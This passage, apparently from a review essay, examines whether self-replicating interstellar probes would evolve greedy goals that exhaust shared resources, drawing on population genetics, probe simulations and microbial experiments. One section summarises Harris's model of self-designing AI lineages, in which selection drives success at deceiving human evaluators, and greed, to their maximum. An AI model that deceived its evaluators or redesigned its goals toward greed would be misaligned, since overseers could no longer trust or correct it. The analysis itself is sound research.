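If greed instead carried a 1 percent disadvantage, perhaps because other probes dismantled some of the greedy ones, the greedy share would level off at the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage, or one probe in 10,000, however long the expansion lasted. A steady supply of mutants is therefore tolerable if something keeps greedy probes at a disadvantage. Nobody has measured Q for the goals of any probe-like machine, and the one-in-a-million mutation rate is only a placeholder.

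### When the resource responds

In the fuel example, greedy probes kept their 10 percent advantage no matter how little fuel remained. Scarcity can reverse such an advantage. When bacteria run short of a nutrient, for instance, those that make an enzyme that releases more of it may do better than those that only consume it. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) models how behavior changes a resource and how the resource, in turn, changes which behavior is more successful.

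When the resource is full, a cooperator in their example earns 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector, while a defector earns 5 and 1. Defection pays better against either opponent, yet a population of defectors averages 1 and a population of cooperators averages 3. When the resource is empty the payoffs swap, so cooperation pays better. Let n be the state of the resource, from 0 for empty to 1 for full, and let x be the share of cooperators. The resource follows

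dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)],

where θ is the rate at which cooperators restore it, relative to the rate at which defectors degrade it. Starting from plenty, defectors take over and run the resource down. Scarcity then favors cooperators, who restore it, and plenty brings the defectors back. Weitz and colleagues call this cycle an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

With less symmetrical payoffs, the swings can grow until the system spends ever longer near each extreme, or they can die away and leave a steady, partly used resource. Weitz and colleagues worked through every ordering of the payoffs under scarcity. If defection is favored in scarcity as well as in plenty, cooperators disappear and the resource goes to zero. Avoiding this collapse is possible only if a cooperator surrounded by defectors does better than another defector would once the resource is depleted, and even then it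 is not guaranteed. The speed at which the resource responds does not change the outcome in their model, but it does matter in the broader framework of *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020), which covers resources that regrow, decay or pass tipping points.

The cycle depends on restrained probes restoring what greedy ones used, and no probe can replace spent fusion fuel. Setting θ to zero in the equations represents probes that can conserve the fuel but not replace it. Suppose the resource starts 99 percent full and nearly all the probes are restrained. Greedy probes take over and deplete it past the halfway point, where restraint becomes the better strategy, and they continue to deplete it while the restrained type recovers. The equations have an exact solution in this case, and about 1 percent of the resource remains by the time restrained probes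 have taken over again. A greedy lineage that had already left for the next star would not experience the shortage that favors restraint.

### Selection that ends in extinction

Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when selection drives a population to extinction, as happens in the invented fuel example. Greedy probes outbreed restrained ones at every step, so selection never starts to favor restraint. Once nearly all the probes are greedy, the population shrinks to 77 percent of its previous size each generation, and a trillion probes fall to one in about 106 generations.

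The decline can also be sudden. Suppose a settlement needs at least 100 machines to keep its factory running, and the spread of greedy copies gradually lowers the number it can support from 500 to 99. The factory keeps running until there are fewer than 100 machines, then stops, and both types die. Ecologists call this dependence on numbers an Allee effect. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, evolving choices about where to settle usually steady a population, but they can destroy it when the Allee effect is strong.

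A greedy minority can be enough to cause a collapse. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models tumour cells that use sugar wastefully and release lactic acid, which is toxic to their neighbours. For one choice of parameters, once the wasteful type makes up about 10 percent of the population, the acid kills cells faster than they can grow. Adaptation can also let in a rival. In *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, the evolution of a predator's diet allows a competing species to invade and wipe the predator out.

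Ordinary game theory does not capture population collapses caused by cheating because it tracks only each strategy's payoff and share of the population. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, a 2017 paper on microbes in a continuously refreshed culture, reported finding no earlier mathematical model that rigorously analysed how cheating causes a whole population to collapse. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster later produced such a collapse in bacteria, described in *Putting theory to the test* (2024).

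Extinction of this kind would do little to protect the cosmic commons, because it happens only after the probes have used up the resource, and it removes only the probes that stayed. A greedy lineage may die out at every star behind the frontier and still have unused stars ahead of it.

### Selection and faulty transmission

A population's average goal can also change without any type outbreeding another, if offspring tend to differ from their parents in a particular direction. The population geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the two causes. Let z be any trait that can be given a number, such as the share of its intake that a probe puts into reproduction. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the equation for one generation as

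change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ_i x_i(f_i/f̄)(z_i′ − z_i),

where z_i′ is the average value among the offspring of type i. The first term is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, and it measures selection. The second measures faulty transmission, the average difference between offspring and parents, with each type weighted by how much it reproduces.

Suppose that half the probes put 40 percent of their intake into reproduction and the other half put in 60 percent, and that the second group leaves 10 percent more offspring. Selection raises the average from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent in one generation. Suppose also that learning leads each probe to build offspring that put in one percentage point more than it did. That adds a full point, twice the effect of selection. Even if putting more into reproduction brought no advantage, the average would still rise by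 a point each generation. A repair system that moved every offspring half a point back towards the original design would cancel the effect of selection in this example.

When z is fitness itself and copying is perfect, the second term is zero and the first is the variance of fitness divided by its mean. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness cannot fall. This is a version of the statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. The version Harris proves assumes each type has a fixed fitness, so it does not apply to the fuel example, where every type's fitness fell as the greedy share grew and average reproduction fell with each generation. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fall in average fitness among probes that share a limited resource.

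### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how long a molecule's genetic message could be before copying errors destroyed it. If a message has L digits and each has a probability u of being miscopied, the copy fidelity, or the chance that a copy contains no error, is (1 − u)^L. This is roughly e^(−uL) when u is small.

Let the correct description reproduce A times as fast as the damaged versions. The correct type then multiplies by Ae^(−uL) each generation for every 1 by which the damaged types multiply, ignoring the rare error that repairs an earlier one. It can hold its place only if Ae^(−uL) is greater than 1, so

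L < ln(A)/u.

If the correct version reproduces ten times as fast as its damaged relatives and copying introduces one error per million digits, the description can be at most about 2.3 million digits long. At one million digits, selection keeps the correct description in about 30 percent of the population, and at two million in only 4 percent. Past 2.3 million, the correct version disappears despite its tenfold advantage.

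Better copying raises the limit much more than a larger advantage does. Raising the advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the limit, to 4.6 million digits, while cutting the error rate tenfold multiplies it by ten, to 23 million. With an advantage of 1 percent and one error per million digits, selection can preserve fewer than 10,000 digits.

If damaged copies cannot reproduce at all, the population dies out above a similar limit. For the population to survive, a probe that builds two offspring and then wears out must make at least one undamaged copy on average, so the maximum length is ln(2)/u, or about 693,000 digits at the same error rate. The theoretical biologist Axel Kowald has modeled this kind of breakdown in interstellar probes.

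The threshold applies only to the parts of the description that affect reproduction. Selection does nothing to preserve the rest, such as the Eudaimonians' instruction to stop racing. Suppose this instruction takes up 1,000 digits, with the same error rate of one per million digits. After 1,000 generations, about 37 percent of lineages would still have it intact. After 10,000 generations, only one in 22,000 would, though all of them could still reproduce just as well.

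### Why a broad peak can beat a high one

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each position is a possible design and the height is its rate of reproduction. Mutation scatters offspring around their parent. If the parent is on a high, narrow peak, most of its offspring land on the slopes below. On a low, broad hill, offspring are nearly as fit as their parents, so the population as a whole may grow faster than one on the peak, an effect called survival of the flattest.

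Harris derives the size of the effect for a smooth, bell-shaped peak. Let h be the height of the peak, d the number of traits that can mutate, and ν the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the square of the peak's width. In the long run the population grows each generation by a factor of

h × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2).

Suppose one peak is as wide as a typical mutation and another is ten times as wide. With two traits, the narrow peak keeps 38 percent of its height and the broad one keeps 90 percent, so the broad peak wins even if the narrow one is twice as high. With ten traits, the narrow peak would have to be about 75 times as high to match the broad one. With perfect copying, the higher peak always wins, because the advantage of a broad peak comes entirely from copying errors.

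For probes this favors crude, sturdy designs over fast, delicate ones, which might hold back a greedy variant that depends on fine adjustments. The same effect could threaten elaborate goals. Many damaged versions of a description would probably still make a machine copy itself, while far fewer would preserve an instruction to survey a system, take a fixed share and stop. The threat to elaborate goals is an inference from the theory, and it holds only if losing the elaborate goal doesn't slow reproduction.

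### Between breakdown and perfect copying

At error rates above the threshold, useful descriptions decay faster than selection can restore them, and a lineage of probes breaks down. Below the threshold, selection preserves working designs while errors keep supplying new ones, so the population adapts. If copying is perfect, no new types arise by miscopying. Selection may still sort the designs present at the start, but after that, evolution by copying error ends.

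The middle range is enormous. If a probe's description is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and correct copies have a tenfold advantage, copying must make fewer than about one error in 3.5 trillion bits to stay below the threshold. Wiley estimates that filling the galaxy would take 100 billion replications, which means copying about 8 × 10^23 bits in all. For no errors to be expected during the whole expansion, the error rate would have to be below about one in 10^24. That is some 200 billion times stricter than the rate needed to keep the probes working.

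An engineer who made copying just reliable enough for a long expansion would have built a population that could evolve. The few errors that got through would mostly be harmless or fatal, and perhaps none would make a probe greedy. But a working fleet is not evidence that its goals are safe from mutation. Even with perfect copying, a probe could deliberately write a different description for its offspring.

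### Machines that design their offspring

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models this last case for AI systems that write their successors. He replaces the landscape with an endlessly branching tree. Each program is a point on the tree, and each branch leads, with a fixed probability, to a successor it might design. Lineages never return to an earlier program because there are so many possible programs. The number that could fit in a terabyte of memory is more than two trillion digits long. In his model, people control each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive, but they do not control what it designs. The theorems do not depend on who sets fitness, so fitness could equally be the fuel and metal that a probe collects at the frontier of an expansion.

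The basic model does not force fitness to rise. A program might design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and so on towards zero. Long-run success depends on the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants multiplies per generation. If program P doubles once and its descendants only replace themselves, P's exponent is 1. If program R only replaces itself, but each of its descendants multiplies by 1.5, R's exponent is 1.5. After 20 generations, P's line has doubled, while R's has grown more than 2,000-fold. Harris proves that a program's exponent never exceeds its ancestor's, and that any line whose exponent stays below that of the whole tree shrinks to a vanishing share.

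This makes a greedy redesign harder to spot. A probe that looks restrained and reproduces slowly may be the ancestor of the fastest-reproducing line if the probes it designs are themselves good designers. Counting only a model's immediate offspring would not reveal this.

Fitness rises to a maximum under a condition that Harris calls η-locking. Every program must have a minimum chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and makes only locked copies. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 1 percent. An unlocked program at that maximum leaves at most 1.98 unlocked offspring per generation, because at least 1 percent are locked. A locked copy of it leaves 2, all locked. The locked line therefore gains about 1 percent on its unlocked parent line each generation, and no line can grow faster. Harris proves that, if fitness has an upper limit, average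 fitness under η-locking approaches the highest reachable value and locked copies take over almost the entire population. Average fitness can keep fluctuating under a weaker condition, which requires only that each program have a minimum chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself.

Locked copies never change their goals, but to preserve the original goals across the population, the makers would have to lock every copy from the beginning and give up whatever redesign could have achieved. The theorem shows that if only some copies are locked, the population ends up preserving the best reproducer that any unlocked copy ever designed, which could well be a greedy one.

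Harris also considers programs whose fitness is the sum of real capability and success in deceiving the people who evaluate them. If the two traits can vary independently, both rise to their maximum under η-locking and limited fitness. The proof uses nothing specific to deception, so greed could replace it. The model predicts machines that are as capable and as greedy as the tree allows wherever a greedier successor gains more resources and greed doesn't interfere with skill.

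These theorems describe the limit after unlimited generations and don't give the time needed to reach it, so they have little bearing on an expansion of three hops. The model also excludes communication between programs, alliances and any response to what other programs do. Because each program has a fixed fitness, the model can show selection for greedy designs, but not the depletion of a shared resource or the harm this would do to the population.

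### How fast learning and redesign can change a population

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) estimates how quickly a population can adapt. In its model, each generation meets one of two conditions, and only individuals who chose the matching action reproduce. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability of the matching condition. The model starts just after the odds have reversed from 40–60 to 60–40. Nearly everyone still follows the old 40–60 split, and only one individual in 10,000 follows the new one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to recover the growth it is losing.

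Under Darwinian evolution, behavior never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare, better lineage outgrows the common one. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals pass on what they learn, so the common lineage closes 10 percent of its remaining gap each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, each generation first creates variants of its own behavior, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. It keeps the best variant and then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

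| Mechanism | Generations until 1% of the initial loss remains | Until 0.1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The ranking depends on how well individuals learn. If the common lineage closed less than about 8 percent of the gap each generation, Darwinian selection would have the higher long-run rate.

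Darwinian selection is slow largely because a rare type takes time to become common. With these numbers, making the better lineage ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. Learning and directed search avoid this delay because they change the majority directly. This weakens the argument that limiting probes to a few long hops would keep their goals from drifting. A copying error that makes probes greedy may need hundreds of generations to spread, but the whole population can change in a few generations if every probe learns from similar experience or receives the same redesign by radio.

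Lo and Zhao also give the search a wrong target, such as a flawed test of what counts as an improvement. The lineage then improves steadily by that test while approaching the wrong behavior as quickly as it would have approached the right one. Trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the population if some lineage still has the right behavior, but the correction is slow when the error is small. If the target were a 62–38 split instead of 60–40, selection would need about 2,700 generations for each hundredfold reduction in the remaining loss.

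The model leaves out mutation, follows only two lineages and assumes that learning always moves towards its target. More important for probes, Lo and Zhao assume that the fastest-growing behavior is the one developers want, which is not true of a probe meant to leave most of a star system alone. Even if its designers tested every redesign perfectly for restraint, by the same mathematics any greedy lineage that existed would still outgrow the restrained one, at a rate set by how much growth the restraint gives up.

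## Simulations of probe populations that make copying errors

Most researchers who have modelled populations of probes wanted to explain why none has turned up in the solar system. If copying errors eventually stopped the probes, or turned some of them into predators that ate the rest, the galaxy could hold many civilizations and still look empty. The researchers therefore used their models to count probes, and the models are relevant to the burning of shared resources only through their assumptions about errors and resources.

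### Errors in the tools

A probe that builds its offspring from a stored description does not pass on damage such as a dent in its hull, but it may pass on errors in its tools. A badly adjusted lathe can cut inaccurate parts for the offspring's lathe, which then cuts inaccurate parts for the next one. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that such errors would accumulate until the probes could no longer reproduce, even if the description stayed intact. The error threshold is a separate problem that concerns damage to the description itself.

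The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so faulty ribosomes can build faultier ones. In models from the 1970s, ribosomes below a critical accuracy get worse each generation until protein production collapses. Above that accuracy, the error rate settles at a steady level, as it normally does in living cells.

Too little is known about self-replicating machines for a realistic model, so Kowald offers a toy one. Let S be how well a probe works, with 1 for a perfect probe. After n generations,

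S(n) = q^n,

where the quality parameter q is the share of its function that each generation passes on. Kowald sets q at 0.95, a loss of 5 percent per generation. A worse probe also takes longer to build the next one:

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d).

Reproduction stops when S falls to S_d, which he sets at 0.1. With k = 425, the first copy takes 500 years. Stars are five light-years apart and probes fly at 1 percent of light speed, so each flight adds another 500 years. His equations give these figures:

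| Generation | Function left | Years to build one copy | Distance reached (light-years) | Years since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 | 50 | 11,600 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 | 100 | 29,000 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 | 200 | 143,500 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 90,900 | 220 | 324,000 |

The 45th generation would fall below the limit, so the probes never reach 225 light-years. Without errors they would get there in 45,000 years.

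The reach depends heavily on q. A loss of 1 percent per generation allows 229 generations, and a loss of 0.1 percent allows about 2,300. Crossing the galaxy in five-light-year hops takes 20,000 generations, so each generation could lose no more than about one part in 8,700.

Any q below 1 ends in breakdown, because the model has no counterpart to the cell's steady state. Such a state would arise if, for example, each lathe passed half of its error to the next and added a fresh error of 1 percent. The error would then settle at 2 percent, since half of 2, plus 1, is 2. If each lathe passed on all of its error, the total would grow by one percentage point every generation. Checking each new tool against a standard that does not depend on the parent, such as a wavelength of light, would cut the inherited part to almost nothing. Ellery relies on this kind of measurement and calibration when he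 rejects Kowald's prediction of breakdown.

### Would anyone pay for accuracy?

Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes that avoid the breakdown, but he argues that no one would have a reason to. The scientific and military value of visiting a star falls with its distance, and builders prefer results within their own lifetimes. He guesses that an intelligent species might live a few millennia at most, even after abolishing ageing. High accuracy also slows copying, because a stricter factory rejects more parts and needs more inspection machines. Very low accuracy slows it too, so a probe makes its first copy fastest at some level in between. Kowald concludes that builders would choose an accuracy near this level, and that it would be too low to prevent the breakdown.

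The economic part of his argument can be tested with his own equations. To reach a star 15 light-years away, three hops out, the faulty probes need about 3,090 years and perfect ones 3,000. Perfect copying would therefore save time only if it added less than 30 years to the building of each copy. For a star 100 light-years away, that limit rises to about 450 years, which would nearly double the building time, and for one 200 light-years away, to about 2,600. Kowald is therefore right about builders who look ahead only a few millennia, but builders who care about the far side of the galaxy would have good reason to accept longer building times for accuracy.

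His argument requires every builder to be impatient, since a single patient one could fill the galaxy. His premise also concerns biological lifespans, but Wiley suggests that technological species may turn into computerized ones, whose plans need not end after a few thousand years.

The claim about accuracy and speed has less support. Kowald draws the relationship as a curve without numbers, and nothing in it requires the accuracy that gives the greatest speed to lie below the critical level. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, a reply to readers, the metallurgist Marinko (2026) supports half of Kowald's argument by describing self-replication as "murderously expensive if you must pay in precision and schedule". But he weakens the other half by pointing out that a single micron-sized impurity can start a crack in a bearing and destroy it. A probe with slightly dirty steel might fail outright,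 in which case there could be no quickly made probe that works 95 percent as well as its parent.

Marinko contrasts machines with living things, which tolerate enormous error and lose most of their offspring to selection. Kowald's model has no selection, because every probe in a generation works equally well. If some probes' descriptions called for an extra inspection step, their lineages would keep a higher q and continue after the others had stopped. These more accurate lineages would then occupy the frontier, even if the builders had launched mostly probes without that step.

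### Prey and predators on 500 stars

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed that some probes might mutate into predators that take other probes apart for materials. Probes already contain refined metal and working parts, so they may be the easiest source of material for making copies. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) tested whether such predation would clear the galaxy of probes.

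He scattered 500 stars through a ring around the galactic centre, between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years out, and linked neighbours into a branching network with no loops. At each star he solved the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey, with extra terms for travel:

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP − O + I

dP/dt = b′PR − d′P − O′ + I′.

R is the number of prey probes at the star and P the number of predators, both in thousands, and time is in millions of years. Prey copy themselves at rate b, slowing as their number approaches the carrying capacity K, the number the star's resources can support. Predators destroy prey at rate dRP. Each predator makes new predators at rate b′R, so it cannot reproduce without prey. Predators fail at rate d′. O and O′ are departures to neighbouring stars, and I and I′ are arrivals. Departures increase with the number and speed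 of the probes and decrease with the distance to the next star.

In the main run, b is 0.6, d is 1.333, b′ and d′ are both 1, and K is 20. The run begins with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one star. Both spread through the network, and their numbers swing up and down before settling. If all the stars are alike, arrivals and departures cancel in the end, and setting both equations to zero gives

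R = d′/b′ = 1 and P = b(1 − 1/K)/d ≈ 0.43.

Each star therefore ends up with about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. Predation keeps the prey 95 percent below the 20,000 that each star's resources could support, but half a million prey remain across the network, far too many for predation to explain why we see none.

Forgan then varied the conditions.

| Change to the main run | Result |
|---|---|
| Departure rate a million times lower | Stars fill unevenly for 200–400 million years, then reach similar totals |
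| Prey copying rate differs between stars | Total numbers keep oscillating, with a main period of 8.8 million years |
| Carrying capacity differs between stars | Smaller oscillations with no clear period |
| Prey departure rate differs between stars | Prey and predators at one star fall out of step, but their galaxy-wide totals share a period |

Prey survived in large numbers in every run. The result is fairly robust within the model, but predators are present from the start and no probe mutates during the simulation, so the runs give no information about how often copying errors would create predators.

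Because the formula for R contains only the predators' rates, counting prey can also miss a change in the prey themselves. Suppose a greedy variant appears among the prey and copies itself twice as fast as the original design, and predators catch both kinds equally often. The variant replaces the original and the number of predators doubles, but each star still has 1,000 prey.

### A fault in recognizing kin

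Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, question Forgan's assumption that predators live only on prey. A sensible designer would make probes recognize one another as "self", and leave each other alone, even after small mutations. A predator appears when a further mutation breaks this recognition, so that the probe treats its relatives as raw material. It can presumably still mine asteroids as well. Chen and colleagues leave out travel between stars and write

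dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx,

where x is the number of original probes and y the number of predators. The originals multiply at rate α and lose βxy to predation, which adds δxy new predators. Predators fail at rate γ. B is the rate at which originals turn into predators, and A is the rate at which predators multiply by using ordinary resources. Chen and colleagues assume that A exceeds γ, so predators can increase without eating any probes.

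The originals decline whenever y is greater than (α − B)/β. These predators keep growing on rock and metal as that happens, whereas predators that depended on the originals would starve and let them recover. With α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, B = 0.01 and A = 0.95, the decline starts once y passes 1.98. The originals die out, and the predators keep multiplying at a rate of 0.75, compared with 1 for originals that never mutated. The same happens if B is zero and the mutation occurs only once. Chen and colleagues expect new predators to replace the old ones repeatedly while the total keeps growing exponentially.

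The originals die out only if the predators become numerous enough. If a shortage of materials kept y below 1.98, the originals would survive. The equations also treat every probe as within reach of every other, whereas real originals could leave for another star.

This model comes closest to goal mutation of the models here. A fault changes what a machine treats as material, its descendants inherit the change, and they take over while the total number of probes stays as high as before. But the change happens in a single jump from one fixed type to another, and the predators may consume no more of the asteroids than the originals did.

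Chen and colleagues advise against making a probe stop foraging when it can no longer recognize its relatives. Linking the two functions makes it more likely that one mutation will damage both and produce a predator that eats only the original design. In that case A is zero, and the two populations cycle or settle at fixed numbers. Chen and colleagues count that as a failure because they assume the builders want exponential growth. A builder afraid of runaway growth might prefer this outcome, although a later mutation that restored the predators' ability to mine would remove the limit.

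### Whether predators can reach the front

Wiley had already objected to Chyba and Hand on geometric grounds. Probes at the front of an expansion fly outward at full speed and can meet predators only inside planetary systems, where the probes stop to reproduce. Predators must also stop to reproduce, so they never catch up. A predator that reproduced less often could move faster, but it would have too few offspring to follow the probes in every direction.

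Kowald's travel times give a numerical example. If flights and copying each take 500 years, a predator that copies itself only at every second star gains 250 years per hop on prey that copies at every star, so it makes up a 2,000-year delay in eight hops. If each round of copying produces two offspring, one prey line has become 256 by then, while the predator has only 16 descendants.

Wiley concedes that predators could still cut off the region beyond where they arose, and he calls this region a predator shadow. Enough separate mutations around the home star could enclose the whole expansion. He thinks reliable copying makes this unlikely, and he expects the regions reached by different civilizations to overlap and fill the gaps.

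He also assumes that predators must stop for as long as their prey, but a predator that takes over a finished factory might need less time. If it stopped for 100 years instead of 500, it would gain 400 years on every hop and make up a 10,000-year delay in 25 hops, without producing fewer offspring. It would lose this advantage at the front, where there would be no factories ahead of it to take over.

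Ellery replied in 2025 that engineers can prevent the mutations altogether. He would combine several layers of error correction with a Hayflick limit, a maximum number of generations named after the limit on how often human cells divide. Error correction would still miss goals changed by learning or redesign. A generation limit high enough to let probes cross the galaxy would also be far too high to prevent a population explosion. Probes that double each generation outnumber the galaxy's stars after 37 generations, but a probe line making ten-light-year hops needs 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy.

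Even if predators did arise, Ellery expects cycles instead of extinction, with a period of

2π√(τ_prey τ_pred),

where each τ is the characteristic time over which that population grows or declines. Forgan's values give 8.1 million years, close to the 8.6 million he found for a single star without a carrying capacity. The formula is exact only for small swings. Ellery cites Chen and colleagues for his view that predation leaves the galaxy full of probes, and on total numbers they agree. But their original probes do go extinct, which matters a great deal to anyone who cares what the surviving probes are doing.

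### What a simulation of commons-burning would need

The recent models of galactic and cosmic expansion still measure territory. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) counts the planets each simulated civilization holds. In one run, a single civilization takes almost every planet in a galaxy, then declines and levels off. In others, two civilizations that start at similar times each end up with about half the galaxy.

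Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a deliberately simple model with three parameters: how often expansions begin, how fast they travel and when the first could start. The chance that a given galaxy is still untouched is e^(−X), where X is the expected number of expansions that began early enough and near enough to have reached it. At a tenth of light speed, with a start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full by now if more than about one galaxy in a million has launched an expansion. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough, because the volume reached grows with the cube of the speed. Kipping accepts Forgan's finding on predators. His model treats each galaxy as either taken or untouched and does not cover what its new occupants want or use.

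Forgan suggests that a carrying capacity that shrinks over time could represent the exhaustion of materials, but he expects exhaustion to take too long to matter. This is true at his equilibrium, where each star produces about 570 prey every million years. At that rate, an asteroid belt like ours, with material for 13 quadrillion of Freitas's payloads, would last more than a billion times the present age of the universe. Without predators or a fixed capacity, however, a population that began with one probe and doubled every 500 years would use up the whole belt within 27,000 years. The model's fixed limits on population therefore determine, before any simulation is run, whether resources run out.

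No published model appears to combine inherited goals with a resource that runs out. A minimal version could keep Forgan's network and replace his two kinds of probe with a range of them. Let n_i(z) be the number of probes at star i that put a share z of what they take into reproduction, and let m_i be the fraction of the star's usable stock that remains. Then

dn_i(z)/dt = (bzm_i − d)n_i(z) + mutation + arrivals − departures

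dm_i/dt = −em_i Σ_z n_i(z),

where b and d set the rates of copying and failure, and e is the fraction of a full stock that one probe takes per unit of time. Nothing replenishes m_i. Copying errors would move offspring a small step up or down in z, learning could push them steadily one way, and a redesign sent by radio could shift a whole region at once. A version in which restrained probes leave material untouched would also need e to vary with the goal.

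To include Hanson's race, the simulation would have to let probes use the resources they take to travel faster or make extra launches. A run with several rival settlers and perfect copying would isolate the race, and one with a single builder and imperfect copying would isolate the drift of goals. The simulation should also count probes in whole numbers, because equations like Forgan's can let a population shrink to a tiny fraction of one probe and then recover, which would hide the loss of the last restrained lineage.

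The main result would be the share of all reachable resources that went into further spread. Such a simulation could show which mutation rates and rewards lead to burning, but not how likely burning is, because nobody has measured how often a probe's goals would change.

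## Experiments with microbes and digital organisms

People who simulate probes must decide in advance how greed helps and harms a probe, but in living populations nobody has to specify these effects. Bacteria, yeasts and viruses copy an inherited description with occasional errors, compete for shared food and spread into empty territory, and researchers can follow them for hundreds of generations. They do not have goals as a probe would, but experiments with them can show whether selection favors greed around a shared resource and at the edge of an expansion. The results depend heavily on which individuals are next to each other.

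### Restraint among viruses and bacteria

In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and his colleagues grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* together with T4, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), in trays of 96 small wells. T4 enters a cell, copies itself and bursts the cell to release its offspring. A robot regularly moved a sample from each well into fresh food and carried some organisms between wells. Migrants came only from neighbouring wells in one treatment and could come from any well in the other.

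Two strategies evolved, which the team called prudent and rapacious. Rapacious phage drove out prudent phage when they shared a well, but prudent phage produced more virus in a well of their own, because rapacious phage wiped out their bacteria too quickly. Prudent phage dominated under local migration, and rapacious phage evolved under unrestricted migration. A follow-up study, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, found that mutations at a single place in the genome were enough to make T4 rapacious. Nobody knows how many changes would make a probe rapacious.

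A review of research on parasites, *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, explains why local spread has this effect. Parasites that kill quickly use up the hosts around them, until most infected hosts have only infected neighbours. The parasites then cannot spread, and they die out with the cluster. Milder parasites tend to have healthy hosts nearby. If parasites can travel anywhere, those that kill quickly can still reach healthy hosts elsewhere.

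Probes that flew only to neighbouring stars would be closer to the local treatment, while Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy resembles the unrestricted one. But an emptied well could fill again, because the bacteria grew back and the robot kept supplying food, whereas spent fusion fuel is gone permanently. Unlike probes at a frontier, the phage also lived in a closed set of wells, where a rapacious strain eventually returned to places it had already ruined.

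In a later experiment, local spread alone did not produce restraint. Nahum, Harding and Kerr used three strains of *E. coli* in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*. One strain makes a poison that kills a sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows a resistant strain, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the poisoner, because making the poison slows growth even more. If resistant cells grow faster, they displace more poisoners, so more sensitive cells survive and displace the resistant cells.

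Nahum and colleagues let the resistant strain evolve under three conditions and then tested it against its own ancestor. It evolved the most restrained growth when migration was local and all three strains were present. It became a significantly stronger competitor when migrants could go anywhere, or when migration was local but the other two strains were absent. In simulations, the slower spread of fast-growing mutants through a patchy population explained part of the difference after 100 rounds of growth and migration, but not the restraint that remained after 400. That restraint required patches with fast growers to be more likely to die out. A lineage of probes that used up resources quickly would lose in this way only if doing so harmed its own neighbourhood, for instance by strengthening a nearby rival.

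### Yeast at the edge of a colony

Unlike the populations in these two experiments, a yeast colony growing across a dish has a frontier. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) used baker's yeast, which secretes an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars outside the cell. Any nearby cell can absorb these sugars. The cooperators made the enzyme, and the defectors lacked the gene for it. The defectors could also tolerate a drug that slowed the cooperators, so the experimenters could adjust the cooperators' disadvantage by changing the dose.

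Defectors could live alone on other food in the growth medium, though they grew more slowly than cooperators, so cooperators would not lead the advance simply because defectors could not colonize empty ground. In shaken flasks, where all the cells shared the sugar, the cooperators' share fell at every starting frequency when the drug put them at a disadvantage. On solid agar, their share fell at first and then rose as the colony spread. It did not rise on glucose, which needs no enzyme.

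The reversal begins because only the few cells at the very edge produce the next ring of the colony. By chance, each stretch of the edge eventually descends from a single type, and fluorescent labels show the colony as a pie with differently coloured slices. A cooperator slice contains hardly any defectors to exploit the sugar, so it grows faster than its neighbours, bulges outward and widens at their expense.

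Suppose that cells grow at rate 1 on their own, that cooperating lowers a cell's growth rate by c, and that living among cooperators raises it by b. A slice of the population containing only cooperators grows at 1 + b − c, a slice containing only defectors grows at 1, and a lone defector among cooperators grows at 1 + b. The edge of a spreading population advances at a speed proportional to the square root of its growth rate. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the cooperators' edge moves √1.4, or about 1.18, times as fast as the defectors'.

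Defectors can still invade a cooperator slice from behind, but their speed depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which is c. In the same units it is √0.1, about 0.32, so the cooperators' edge moves nearly four times as fast as the invaders. Cooperators stay ahead whenever 1 + b − c exceeds c, which rearranges to the condition that Van Dyken and colleagues give:

(1 + b)/2 > c.

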